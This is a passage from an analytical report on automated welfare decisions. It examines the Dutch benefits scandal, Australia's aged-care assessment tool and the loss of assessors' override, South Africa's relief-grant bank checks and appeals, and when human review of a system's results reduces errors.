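The agency finished nearly all its full assessments of individual cases by the end of 2025, according to a government progress report, 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). The remaining work is mainly compensation for additional losses. The government wants to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027, but one of the main routes, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, handles about 300 claims a month and needs to handle at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

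Besides losing money, some families had their children taken into care. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that the government will not re-examine all of these families' files for now, despite promising to. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, according to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*.

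On the same day, the country's highest administrative court ruled on the cases of parents who suspect that the agency wrongly recorded intent or gross negligence against them. Seven years after the model's last monthly run, some parents were still trying to find out what the agency had written about them. The agency had refused them compensation and must now give more information in these cases, according to Raad van State's *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan ‘Opzet/Grove Schuld’-kwalificatie* (2026).

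### What a reviewer would have needed

To contradict a score, a reviewer needs to know which facts about the application raised it. The agency accepted this when it designed a replacement model, which it tested on 500 rent benefit applications in 2021. The new model selected an application if, for example, the stated rent changed three times in quick succession. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, the reviewer knew the reason for the selection and told the applicant, who could then explain that the landlord had made a mistake.

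Even with reasons, reviewers would have needed to know how often high-scoring applications turned out to be correct to judge how much weight to give a score. Between 60% and 70% of selected applications ended in a cut, but that figure is not a reliable measure of the model's accuracy because it includes parents who had merely failed to answer a letter. The agency also used reviewed cases as new examples for the model. If it counted those parents' applications as incorrect, it was training the model to find people who don't answer letters. A fairer test would have been to take a random sample of applications, settle each one by obtaining any missing documents, and compare the results with the scores.

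Nationality is a different kind of reason because nothing in a parent's file could have rebutted it. A reviewer can establish that a daycare centre is next to the parent's office, but "not Dutch" is true, and it is not evidence of a mistake. With a list of reasons, reviewers would at least have known to disregard that part of the score. They would also have seen, hundreds of times a month, that the agency was counting nationality against people, years before the regulator's investigators obtained the model's scorecards.

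## Australia's aged-care assessments, which assessors cannot override

Older Australians who want government-funded help at home, such as nursing, cleaning or help with showering, must first have an assessment. An assessor asks about the person's health and daily life and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire whose software calculates how much funding the person should get. Since 1 November 2025, when a new program called Support at Home began, assessors have had to accept the software's result for ongoing home care even when they think it is wrong.

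The Australian assessor has met the person and knows every answer in the assessment, but cannot change the outcome. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the assessor has epistemic access without causal power. The Dutch officials had the reverse problem, because they could decide a case either way but did not know why they had been given it.

### From the interview to a funding level

A person still makes the formal decision. According to internal emails and briefing notes in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), an *assessment delegate* with legal powers under the Aged Care Act 2024 approves each applicant's access to services and decides their *classification*, or funding level. But the Act requires the delegate to follow the Aged Care Rules 2025, which the department reads as allowing only the level that the software produces.

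The software assesses a person's needs in three layers. It starts with what the person can do, then accounts for how well their existing help meets their needs, and finally adjusts for "compounding factors" that make their case more complex than similar ones. Suppose two widowers can neither shower nor cook unaided. One has a daughter who comes every morning, and the other has nobody. The first layer rates both men the same, but the second gives a higher level to the man without help. If he is also losing his memory, the third layer may raise his level further.

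The third layer uses regression equations, which give each factor a weight and add up the results. In an invented example, memory loss adds 4 points and repeated falls add 3, so a man with both scores 7 and passes the threshold of 6 for the next level. An official wrote in October 2025 that the Rules set out the first two layers but not these equations. A family with every answer and a copy of the Rules therefore couldn't check the calculation. The omission is also hard to reconcile with the department's position that the Rules themselves fix each person's level.

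A separate algorithm assigns a priority category, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). A mistake can therefore leave someone with too little help or too long a wait.

Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that the department insists the tool is a rules-based algorithm and not artificial intelligence. The distinction makes no difference to someone assessed at too low a level, though it may affect which federal policies apply to the tool.

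### How assessors lost the override

The tool came from a royal commission on aged care, which recommended a single assessment process in 2021. The department collected 22,002 assessments in a three-month pilot that began in April 2023, then hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing later released that review with its emails.

Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data were good enough to build a classification system that would run alongside human funding decisions in 2024–25. It thought it wise to operate such a system for a while before letting it determine anyone's funding. Its review did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker, and it urged the department to validate the data further.

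The pilot also had gaps in its evidence. Assessors used the scales for incontinence and depression with fewer than 3% of participants (at most about 660 people), probably because few others met the criteria. They very rarely used the tests for memory and thinking during the first half of the pilot, until the department reminded them that these tests were important. The total of 22,002 assessments is therefore a poor measure of how much evidence there was on any one kind of need.

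*What are human assessors good for*, in The Medical Republic, reports that a Senate hearing was told the government decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. That budget was released in May 2024, about a year after the pilot began. The timing suggests that the government made a choice about spending and policy well before officials rewrote the assessors' manual.

Assessors seem to have learned of it much later. HelloCare (2026), an aged-care news site, reports that they had been told they could apply clinical judgement to the algorithm's results. The department planned to release a new manual on 31 October 2025, the day before the launch, and wrote talking points for calls to every assessment organisation. The manual limited overrides to short-term programs, such as end-of-life care, and to residential care. Assessors were not to use overrides to move someone between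 levels of ongoing home support, such as from level 3 to level 4. The limit also applied to Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, though officials suggested that assessors consider culturally appropriate tests within the questionnaire.

In their notes, officials anticipated an awkward question, which began "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement" and asked how anyone would know that the result was correct. They suggested citing the 22,000 assessments and replying that assessors still used their judgement when they completed the questionnaire.

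The override function stayed in the software for the permitted cases. Users had to give a reason for each override, and the department planned to monitor overrides and raise improper ones with the assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts. For ongoing home care, the function is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. The rules themselves forbid the override, unlike in Poland's employment service.

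Critics and the department disagree about whether the system was tested. According to *Coalition puts the care back into aged care*, a release from The Nationals, an opposition party, officials told senators that the algorithm in use had no live trial before the launch. The department cites the pilot and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that it used to adjust the algorithm. These accounts are compatible because the department tried out the questions on a large scale and used the answers to build and revise the algorithm, but did not try out the final version under the new law, with nobody able to correct its results.

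The plan for 2024–25 was to run the classification system alongside human decisions. If the department recorded how often the two disagreed, and in which direction, those records would test the formula better than anything in the public debate.

The government did not consult providers or consumer advocates before removing assessors' power to override the assessment tool, according to Senate evidence reported by the Aged Care Guide, a website for people seeking care. Lynda Henderson, a consultant who served on the working group that helped design the tool, told HelloCare that the result was a fundamental betrayal of what the group had intended.

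### Consistency and professional judgement

The department says the ban on overrides exists because delegates have no legal power to depart from the Rules. This explains why an individual assessor must comply. It also means that a delegate who accepts the result is not unlawfully fettering a discretion, because the law gives them none. But it does not justify the policy, since the government wrote the Rules and could change them.

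The better argument for barring overrides is consistency. The department says that people with similar characteristics and needs should receive the same funding, and that aged-care money is limited. An older person's care should not depend on which assessor visits, and the widely differing approval rates of American disability judges show that this risk is real. A fixed formula also makes spending easier to predict. Cost was plausibly part of the government's motive, given the timing of its decision, but the timing alone does not prove it.

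The formula makes only the calculation consistent. Two assessors can still disagree about whether a man who showers by holding on to the towel rail "needs help". An assessor who expects the result to be too low and cannot correct it also has a reason to change the answers to get the level they think is right. It is unclear how often this happens, but it would be harder to check than an open override, which leaves a written reason for the department to review. The changed answers look like any others and end up in the data that officials use to refine the algorithm.

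Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* explains that experts originally scored how much support people would need based on their assessment answers. The formula therefore roughly reproduces how experts would typically judge those answers, and an override would replace that with one assessor's judgement of the person. The assessor has their own leanings, but may also know things the questionnaire doesn't cover, such as that the daughter who comes every morning is about to move to Perth. Whether overrides improve decisions depends on whether this extra knowledge outweighs the assessor's leanings in practice, which could well differ between routine and complicated cases.

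Open Forum also argues that the tool's errors compound, because each of its 11 clinical tests has its own error rate. If every test were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 11 would be right only 57% of the time. But assessors use only the tests that a case requires, some errors cancel out, and many are too small to move anyone across a threshold. The article's more serious point is that no studies have measured how well the assessments predict the services people go on to use or how they fare. Without such studies, neither side can say how accurate the formula is, and the article's concern that the algorithm may systematically give people less than experts would is reasonable but unproven.

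Sam Rae, the aged-care minister, has defended the system by saying that the algorithm does not replace assessors. HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn’t replace assessors* (2026) reports that workers disagree. Rae is right that assessors still conduct the interview, so the comparison with Robodebt, which an independent member of parliament put to him on 9 February 2026, is inexact. But assessors have lost control over the result. At a hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what the assessors were for if they could not override the algorithm and their qualitative observations did not count.

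### What the complaints and reviews show

A person who disagrees with their level has 28 days from receiving the decision to ask the department to reconsider it. According to *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a page by the opposition politician David Batt, officials told senators that the department received 989 requests to review the tool's decisions in the first five months of the tool's use, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. The Nationals describe this as a nearly six-fold rise, but the periods differ in length, and the monthly average rose fourteen-fold, from about 14 to about 198.

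Some of that increase would probably have occurred even if the tool were accurate. When assessors could adjust a result during the assessment, they must have settled some disagreements before anyone made a formal request. The program and its fees were also new, and people learned from press coverage that others were challenging their results.

The Aged Care Guide reports the outcomes of 541 requests for review. Reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. People withdrew 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers thus changed 59% of the decisions they reconsidered, or 24% of all 541.

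Neither percentage is the tool's error rate, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a wrong result. If assessors kept up the 2024–25 pace of 200,000 assessments a year, they completed about 83,000 in those five months, and the 132 changed decisions would be about 0.16% of them. This figure is rough, because not every assessment leads to a home-care level. It would be the error rate only if everyone who did not ask for a review had been assessed correctly, but a frail person may not manage to write to the department within 28 days, and someone whose level is too high has no reason to complain.

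The reviews may also miss errors in the formula itself. Reviewers probably have to apply the same Rules as the original delegate. If so, they can correct a wrong answer in the questionnaire but not a formula that gives too little weight to, say, memory loss. Many of the 132 changes may then reflect mistakes by assessors rather than by the software, and the 92 affirmed decisions would show only that the department had applied the formula properly, not that the level suited the person.

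Individual cases suggest what a formula can miss. In *Senate Speech*, Senator Paul Scarr described someone with motor neurone disease, which progressively paralyses people, who had sought additional support. He criticised the result and the assessor's inability to override it. The Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) cites the same disease. A score that reflects mainly what a person can do today could be accurate on the day of the interview and badly wrong three months later, and an assessor who knows the disease would expect this. Such cases are a good reason to allow some way of correcting the result, though they cannot show how many people need it.

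A proper estimate would require a random sample of assessments, including those of people who never complained. Two experienced clinicians would separately reassess each person without seeing the software's result, so that the study could also measure how much clinicians disagree with each other. If the clinicians agreed closely with each other but often differed from the software, the case for an override would be strong. If they differed from each other as much as from the software, the department's argument for consistency would look much stronger.

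### The bill, the Ombudsman and the government's alternative

In October 2025, before the launch, the Senate Community Affairs References Committee's *Aged care service delivery* urged the Inspector-General of Aged Care, an independent watchdog, to consider an urgent review of the assessment system. By February 2026, care providers and their industry bodies had long been concerned about the quality of the tool's decisions, according to *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* (Egan, 2026). Later that month, a group of crossbench politicians, who belong to neither the government nor the main opposition, wrote to Rae in *Implementation of Aged Care Reforms* (2026) that many constituents were struggling with the new assessment system, and asked for a timetable for fixing the reforms.

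In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman began an investigation, which HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) criticised for examining complaints rather than the algorithm. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), the Human Rights and Age Discrimination Commissioners welcomed the investigation and said that older people needed human oversight, transparency and access to review. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) later listed flaws in the tool, long waits and the structure of co-payments among the problems that may be undermining the program's aim of helping people stay at home.

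The opposition introduced a bill in June 2026 to restore the override, with the Greens and Pocock as co-sponsors. According to Aged Care Insite, a trade news site, assessors could overturn a result if they believed the tool had under-identified someone's needs or priority, decision notices would have to be more transparent, and anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 could get a backdated reassessment. Without the backdated reassessments, the override would help only people assessed in the future.

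Before the Senate passed the bill on 2 July, the government announced that it would allow human intervention in "outlier" cases. HelloCare called this a modest administrative fix that did not restore human judgement. To become law, the bill also had to pass the House of Representatives, where the government has a majority. In late October, assessors still had no legal authority to replace a result.

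The Ombudsman reported on 26 October 2026 and found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman said that public information did not adequately explain how answers produced results, and that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, the department's official had written that it was not a black box and that independent experts could examine it, but the official and the Ombudsman were using the term differently. The formula is simple enough for an expert to follow, but this did not help people outside the department until the department published it.

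That official was commenting on a "Rec 17.1" whose third point concerned expert scrutiny. This matches the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendation on automated decisions, so officials seem to have been discussing that recommendation before the launch. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, eleven months after the launch and less than three weeks before the Ombudsman's report. The Ombudsman welcomed the publication but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce a result.

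The Ombudsman found that the department had not complied with that recommendation or with the Commission's other recommendation on automation, which concerned an audit body. The second finding seems a little harsh on the department, because the Commission had addressed the audit body recommendation to the government as a whole.

The Ombudsman noted that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The Ombudsman's findings concern how the department ran and explained the system. The investigation did not check whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or estimate how often they were wrong, so the findings would stand even if the algorithm proved accurate.

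The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. The government expects a review process for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of the funding and priority calculations, and expects to publish the report in the first half of 2027.

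The Senate Community Affairs References Committee's *Support at Home Program* gives 24 November 2026 as the reporting date for an inquiry that the Senate set up three days after the program's launch. The committee recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithms and that the government review what older people pay towards their care, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) describes the committee's report as interim and says the committee found that flawed scoring delayed care and forced people into hospitals or residential care too early.

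That claim is stronger than the Ombudsman's and harder to establish. Testing it would require comparing people the tool placed too low with similar people it placed correctly, and nobody can reliably tell the two groups apart without a study of the tool's accuracy. Yesil Science also makes the fair point that an override would not fix the formula. If clinicians kept having to correct the same kind of case, the department would need to change the weights as well.

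### Three ways to let a person correct the result

The proposals differ in who may change a result and in which direction. Under a *free override*, the assessor or delegate can raise or lower it. The Senate's bill would allow only an *upward override*. The government's planned route appears to be *escalation*, in which someone else decides cases that meet certain criteria. The Ombudsman's proposal is closest to a free override, but the delegate would have to satisfy a test before using it.

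An invented example shows how the choice affects people. Suppose the tool assesses 1,000 people and gives 50 too low a level, 50 too high a level and 900 the correct one. Assessors recognise 40 of the errors in each direction. They also wrongly disagree with 40 of the correct results. Because they have just met someone who needs help, they want to raise 30 of these and lower only 10. Under escalation, suppose they refer everyone whose level they think is too low. Suppose also that the central reviewer rejects all 30 mistaken referrals but accepts only 8 of the 40 correct ones because the criteria are strict.

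| Design | Too low | Too high | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Free override | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Upward override only | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Strict escalation | 42 | 50 | 92 |

The free override leaves the fewest errors here because assessors correct 80 errors and introduce only 40. If they introduced more than they corrected, the override would increase the number of errors. It also lets an official cut someone's care below the level the formula gives, which some older people would have good reason to fear.

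An upward override removes this danger and leaves the fewest people without enough help. That is a sensible priority if a missed shower or an unnoticed fall does more harm than an extra hour of cleaning. However, errors on the high side accumulate, and where money is limited, each unnecessary increase may delay care for someone else. About 100,000 people were waiting just for an assessment in mid-2026, according to the Nationals' release. The department could limit unnecessary increases by requiring written reasons and checking a sample of cases. It could also compare how often different assessors override, since one who raises half of all results is probably applying their own standard.

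Escalation protects consistency best, because a small team can apply the same standard across the country and notice when similar cases keep arriving. But the reviewer has not met the person and relies on the assessor's notes. Each referral also takes time, and people were already waiting an average of 53.5 days for an assessment in October 2025, according to the federal audit office's page *Aged care single assessment system*. If assessors referred 5% of 200,000 assessments a year, the team would receive 10,000 cases, or about 40 every working day, roughly four times the rate of review requests in the tool's first five months. A team too small to handle that many would have to tighten its criteria or let people wait.

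The value of the January route will therefore depend heavily on what counts as "exceptional". A man whose motor neurone disease is advancing quickly might qualify. The widower whose daughter is moving to Perth probably would not, because his situation is ordinary, but he too could be given a level that his assessor knows is too low.

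## South Africa's relief grant and the right to appeal

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to roughly 8 million adults aged 18 to 59 who have little or no income. Software decides who gets it and checks every recipient again each month. No official looks at an ordinary case, so anyone the software wrongly refuses depends on the appeal. Since 2021, the rules have barred people from giving the appeal tribunal any new evidence.

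The government introduced the grant in May 2020 as temporary pandemic relief, according to High Court judge Twala (2025) in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. It has kept renewing the grant, most recently until March 2028 (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

### How a deposit becomes income

The South African Social Security Agency checks each applicant against several public databases, including the government payroll, the unemployment insurance fund, the student aid scheme and the tax authority's employment records. May (2026) reports in *Digital Profiteers (Part One)* that the tax data could lag by 18 months and that employers did not always update the unemployment records. Someone who lost a job last year may therefore still appear to have one. Brenton van Vrede, who manages the agency's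 grants operations, admitted that "a lot of people got excluded that should not have been excluded".

The agency turned to the banks for more recent information. Every month it sends them a list of people, and the banks' software adds up the deposits in each person's account and reports whether the total exceeds R624, the income limit. If the bank result conflicts with the databases, the bank result prevails. Van Vrede thought errors unlikely because the program only does addition. When people complained, technical staff checked whether the program had made a mistake. This check can find a wrong total, but it can't show whether a correct total includes money the person never earned.

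Buhle Sibya, an unemployed mother in KwaZulu-Natal, received the grant until January 2023, when the agency told her that the bank check had found additional income. She testified that the only money she had received was R1,000 towards her mother's burial.

A loan between two grant recipients can cause both to lose a month's grant. In an invented example, Sipho earns R300 from odd jobs in October and borrows R400 from his sister Zanele, who also receives the grant. His deposits total R700, so he loses a month's grant. In November he repays her. She has also earned R250 that month, so her deposits total R650 and she loses a month's grant too. The software has counted the same R400 as income twice, and the family has lost R740 in grants.

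The National Treasury defends counting gifts and loans. According to allAfrica's *Government appeals ruling that R370 grant regulations are unconstitutional and unlawful*, the Treasury treats any money a person could live on that month as income or support. Someone who receives a R1,000 gift one month and nothing the next would lose only the first month's grant. This is a coherent rule for emergency relief, and Sipho's loan would count under it because he could buy food with the money. But money for a burial doesn't help anyone survive the month, and because the bank check cannot distinguish it from money that does, the software fails to apply the government's own definition.

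### The High Court case

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, went to court in 2023 with testimony from 79 people. They relied mainly on section 27 of the Constitution, which gives everyone a right of access to social security, including social assistance if they cannot support themselves and their dependants. The state must take reasonable measures, within its available resources, to realise this right over time. The two groups also relied on the right to equality.

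Twala ruled largely in their favour on 23 January 2025.

| Rule or practice | What the court ordered |
|---|---|
| People may apply only online | The agency must also accept applications at its offices |
| Any deposit can count as income or financial support | Only regular money counts: earnings from work, business or investments, or support the person has a legal right to receive |
| Software checks databases and bank accounts | The rules allowing both checks are invalid |
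| People may not submit new evidence on appeal | They may submit it |
| Payments stop if the year's budget runs out | The limit is invalid |
| Some approved applicants go unpaid | This is unlawful, and the agency must produce a plan within four months |
| The grant is R370 and the income limit R624 | Both amounts are invalid, and the minister must produce a plan within four months to raise them progressively |

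Twala accepted that a programme of this size needs safeguards against fraud, but held that they must be reasonable and fair. People can apply for South Africa's other grants in person, and he saw no good reason to treat this one differently. The government had suggested that rural applicants could borrow a phone from relatives or their chief. Twala called the chief's phone irrelevant and pointed out that remote areas may have no network.

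Both sides agreed that the databases were unreliable, and Twala found it absurd to expect claimants to keep the government's own records up to date. He called the bank check a "blunt instrument", a phrase the agency had used in its reports. Some people have no bank account, and others share one with relatives, so their relatives' money looks like theirs.

Twala also concluded that the government had kept these checks partly to reduce the number of recipients. The government estimated that 18.3 million people were eligible but budgeted for only 10.5 million. Keeping an inaccurate check is consistent with that motive, but the agency may instead have had no better one. His criticism of the checks would probably stand even if an appeal court rejected his view of the motive.

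The number of people the system wrongly excludes is hard to estimate. The judgment cites an October 2021 estimate that the agency was wrongly rejecting 4.5 million of 13 million eligible claimants, or about 35%. But that estimate predates April 2022, when the government gave the bank result priority over the databases and made applications online-only.

Between March and April 2022, applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes the fall in approvals to the new digital process. However, the approval rate was about 69% in both months, so approvals fell because fewer people applied, not because the software refused a larger share. Online-only applications may explain part of this, but the government cut the income limit from R595 to R350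 at the same time (it later raised the limit to R624 to settle another lawsuit). People who have no phone and never apply do not appear in refusal or appeal figures, so an agency that watches only those figures will miss their exclusion.

### An appeal on the same evidence

The regulations give people 90 days to appeal through the electronic platform to an independent tribunal whose members the minister appoints. Appellants "may not submit any evidence or information" that they did not give the agency when they applied. Sibya could not have sent the tribunal an undertaker's invoice unless she had already sent it with her application. Because the agency repeats the bank check every month, a payment can also reach an applicant's account long after the application, when it is too late to submit evidence explaining it.

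The government's lawyers conceded in the High Court that this appeal was too narrow and should become a complete rehearing with new evidence. Twala ordered the word "not" deleted from the rule, but the government appealed, which suspended all his orders.

At the appeal hearing in August 2026, Herman van Eeden, counsel for the agency and the Department of Social Development, said that the agency tells people why it refused them, they correct their information in the relevant database, and the appeal tribunal checks the databases again (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). This could help someone whose old job still appears in the unemployment records, if the record changes in time. It wouldn't help Sipho, because his bank record is accurate and he needs to explain the deposit, which he can't do in any database.

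Very few appeals succeed. The Citizen reported in 2024 that the department had approved about 2% of roughly 10 million appeals, although its figure of 112,000 approvals is closer to 1%. Jason Brickhill, counsel for the two groups, told the appeal court that people now lodge a million appeals a month and that 99% fail, which he called a "massive red flag".

The tribunal may refuse most appeals because it repeats the software's mistakes, or because most of the people appealing are ineligible. The success rate doesn't show which explanation is right, because a tribunal that looks at the same data as the software will usually reach the same result whether or not the data are right. In Australia's aged-care system, reviewers changed more than half of the decisions they reconsidered, but far fewer people asked for a review. South Africa's department could find out by telephoning a random sample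 of people whose appeals failed and asking them to explain their deposits. If even one in ten people appealing had a good case, about 100,000 appeals a month should succeed, but only about 10,000 do.

### The government's defence

Van Eeden told the court that about 15 million people are on the system and that replacing automation with human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis" (GroundUp, *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*). He also said that a grant awarded month by month needs fast checks. Treasury's counsel, Gilbert Marcus, argued that any programme spending public money must guard against fraud and waste, and that with millions of applications "some compromises have to be made" (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*).

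Van Eeden is surely right that staff could not review 15 million people's cases every month. At ten minutes per case, that would take more than 15,000 full-time reviewers. But reviewing only the million monthly appeals at the same pace would take about 1,040. The real number could be several times higher, because ten minutes may be too short and a fairer appeal would attract more people. Even then, hiring the reviewers would be an ordinary budget decision and would not paralyse the system.

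The budget argument is more serious. Treasury says the wider changes could bring the cost to as much as R139 billion a year, compared with R35.2 billion in March 2025. Most of that would come from paying more people a larger grant, which is separate from whether the checks are accurate.

Treasury also estimated the cost of ignoring gifts and loans. Twala describes this in one place as an increase of up to R60 billion a year and in another as an increase *to* R60 billion. The second seems more plausible, because R60 billion a year would pay 13.5 million people R370 a month. Adding R60 billion to current spending would pay for more people than the government believes are eligible. Twala considered the estimates speculative.

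In its grounds of appeal, the government says Twala mistook a temporary measure for a permanent anti-poverty programme and that his definition of income would let people qualify in months when they had enough money. Treasury argues that he made spending decisions that belong to the government. The department also denies that online applications are a barrier, and points out that the two groups relied on complaints posted on X. This is poor evidence, since people without internet access could not have complained there. At the hearing, Judge Pieter Meyer asked about people "without the means to even buy a cellphone". Van Eeden said agency offices now have self-help kiosks, but Brickhill replied that the agency had only piloted them at some offices.

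The government also warns that if Twala's order took effect at once, the bank and database checks would disappear, and it wants at least 12 months to respond to any ruling against it. This warning has some force, because without either check the agency would have only the applicant's own declaration and a questionnaire. An editor's note in allAfrica's *Government ordered to "progressively increase" the grant and income threshold* adds that the agency's system cannot currently separate income from other payments, and that it is unclear how it could. The simplest solution may be for the agency to treat a high total as a reason to question the person before refusing them, much as Australian officers did with income discrepancies before Robodebt.

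Twala gave the government permission to appeal in March 2025 because of the case's complexity and public importance. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the appeal on 25 August 2026 and, Damons reports, had not ruled by 25 November. The agency's contracts with six banks, which run until July 2027, extend the checks to other grants, including those for children, disabled people and older people. In IEJ's *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026), the two groups accuse Treasury of using conditions on the agency's budget to force this expansion.

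### What an effective appeal needs

*Contestability* is the practical ability of affected people to challenge a decision and have it changed. For Sipho, it begins with *notice*, because he has to learn of the agency's refusal in time to appeal. The government partly blames missed payments on people who have not updated their phone numbers, but a refusal sent to an old number would not reach them either.

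Sipho also needs *reasons* that he can answer. The Global Center on AI Governance, which joined the appeal as a friend of the court (an outside party that offers legal argument), asked for "individualised, intelligible reasons" instead of a bare rejection. In Sipho's case, this would mean naming the R400 deposit and its date. But according to Van Vrede, the banks report only that a person's deposits exceed the limit, so the agency may not know which deposit caused the refusal. To identify it, the agency would have to collect more of people's bank records, which would intrude further on their privacy. Alternatively, it could tell Sipho the total and the month and let him check his own statement.

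*New evidence* has to include evidence that poor people can obtain. Brothers and sisters seldom sign loan agreements, so the tribunal would often have to rely on a statement from someone like Zanele. Some people would lie, but the agency could check a sample of statements, and each false one it accepted would cost it R370 a month. Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa (2026), lawyers for the friend of the court, argue in *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* that without human review the system fails to capture how people with informal livelihoods live.

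Evidence is of little use unless the reviewer has the power to act on it. If the law treats every deposit as income, a tribunal member who believes Sipho must still refuse him, like the Australian assessors who must accept a funding level they think is wrong. Twala's narrower definition of income therefore matters to appeals as much as the order that allows new evidence.

The tribunal, like the applicant, needs a deadline. Twala doubted that a broader appeal would be enough, because people would wait too long between applying and getting a result. Someone who wins after four months is owed R1,480 in back pay, but has already gone hungry for those months. The agency could keep paying existing recipients until the tribunal decides, though some people would then appeal just to keep being paid. A successful appeal must also lead to a payment. According to the judgment, between 10% and 15% of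 approved applicants did not receive their money each month.

Finally, people need a way to appeal without the internet, such as at an office counter or by telephone. The regulations allow someone else to appeal on a person's behalf, but that helper must also use the electronic platform. Twala's order opens the agency's offices to applications but does not change the separate rule that appeals must be lodged online. Even if the Supreme Court of Appeal upholds the whole order, a woman without a phone could apply at the counter but would still have to go online to appeal.

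## Whether officials catch a system's mistakes

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions about benefits and gets 5% of them wrong. An official reviews them all, corrects 30% of the errors and wrongly changes 2% of the correct decisions. The official fixes 150 of the 500 errors but adds 190 new ones, because 9,500 of the decisions were already correct. After the review, 540 decisions are wrong instead of 500.

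Review reduces the number of errors only if

catch rate × error rate > false-change rate × share of results that were correct

The *catch rate* is the share of wrong results that the official corrects, and the *false-change rate* is the share of correct results that the official makes wrong. In the example, the system is wrong in 5% of cases, and the official has a catch rate of 30% and a false-change rate of 2%. The official therefore corrects 1.5% of all results (0.30 × 0.05) but makes 1.9% wrong (0.02 × 0.95). To break even, the official would have to catch 38% of the errors or lower the false-change rate to about 1.6%.

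The same official can improve one system's decisions and worsen another's:

| System's error rate | Errors before review | Errors fixed | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 30 | 198 | 268 |
| 5% | 500 | 150 | 190 | 540 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 300 | 180 | 880 |

At these rates, review helps only if the system gets more than 6.25% of cases wrong. Improving the software could therefore make a useful review harmful, even if the agency's officials work exactly as before.

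This count treats all errors as equally bad, which they seldom are. If the official mostly reverses wrongful refusals and the errors they add are mostly small overpayments, the review may be worth having even though the total number of errors rises. In the 5% example, the review does more good than harm if the average error fixed is at least 1.27 times as harmful as the average error added (190 ÷ 150).

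### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias lowers the catch rate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two forms of it. In an error of *commission*, someone acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. For example, a caseworker might cut a benefit because the software has matched the claimant with a stranger's job. In an error of *omission*, someone overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it. The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, raises the false-change rate by leading people to discount useful advice, often after they have seen the system make a mistake.

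Rejecting good advice may be a more common failing than following bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, but both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. The experiment did not test for errors of omission. Its percentages also depend partly on how often the advice was wrong, so they cannot be used directly in the formula. Still, they are a reason to worry about officials who reject correct advice as well as those who agree too easily.

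Whether officials trust a system too much or too little probably depends on the task. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that research on automation bias mostly concerns questions whose answers people could in principle find out, such as what is wrong with a patient or an aircraft. Research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns predictions, such as which defendants will commit another offence. Government work includes both. An officer can check whether someone had a job in March by phoning the employer, but nobody can check today whether a child will come to harm next year. An officer who disagrees with a score for that risk can therefore offer only another prediction.

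People may also follow advice when it fits what they already believe and reject it when it doesn't, which researchers call *selective adherence*. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues review several studies of this pattern in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In one pair of experiments, participants evaluating teachers were given a prediction that contradicted other evidence. They showed no general automation bias, but were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. If officials behave this way, an average catch rate of 30% could hide a rate of 50% for one group of claimants and 10% for another.

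### Advice that discriminates

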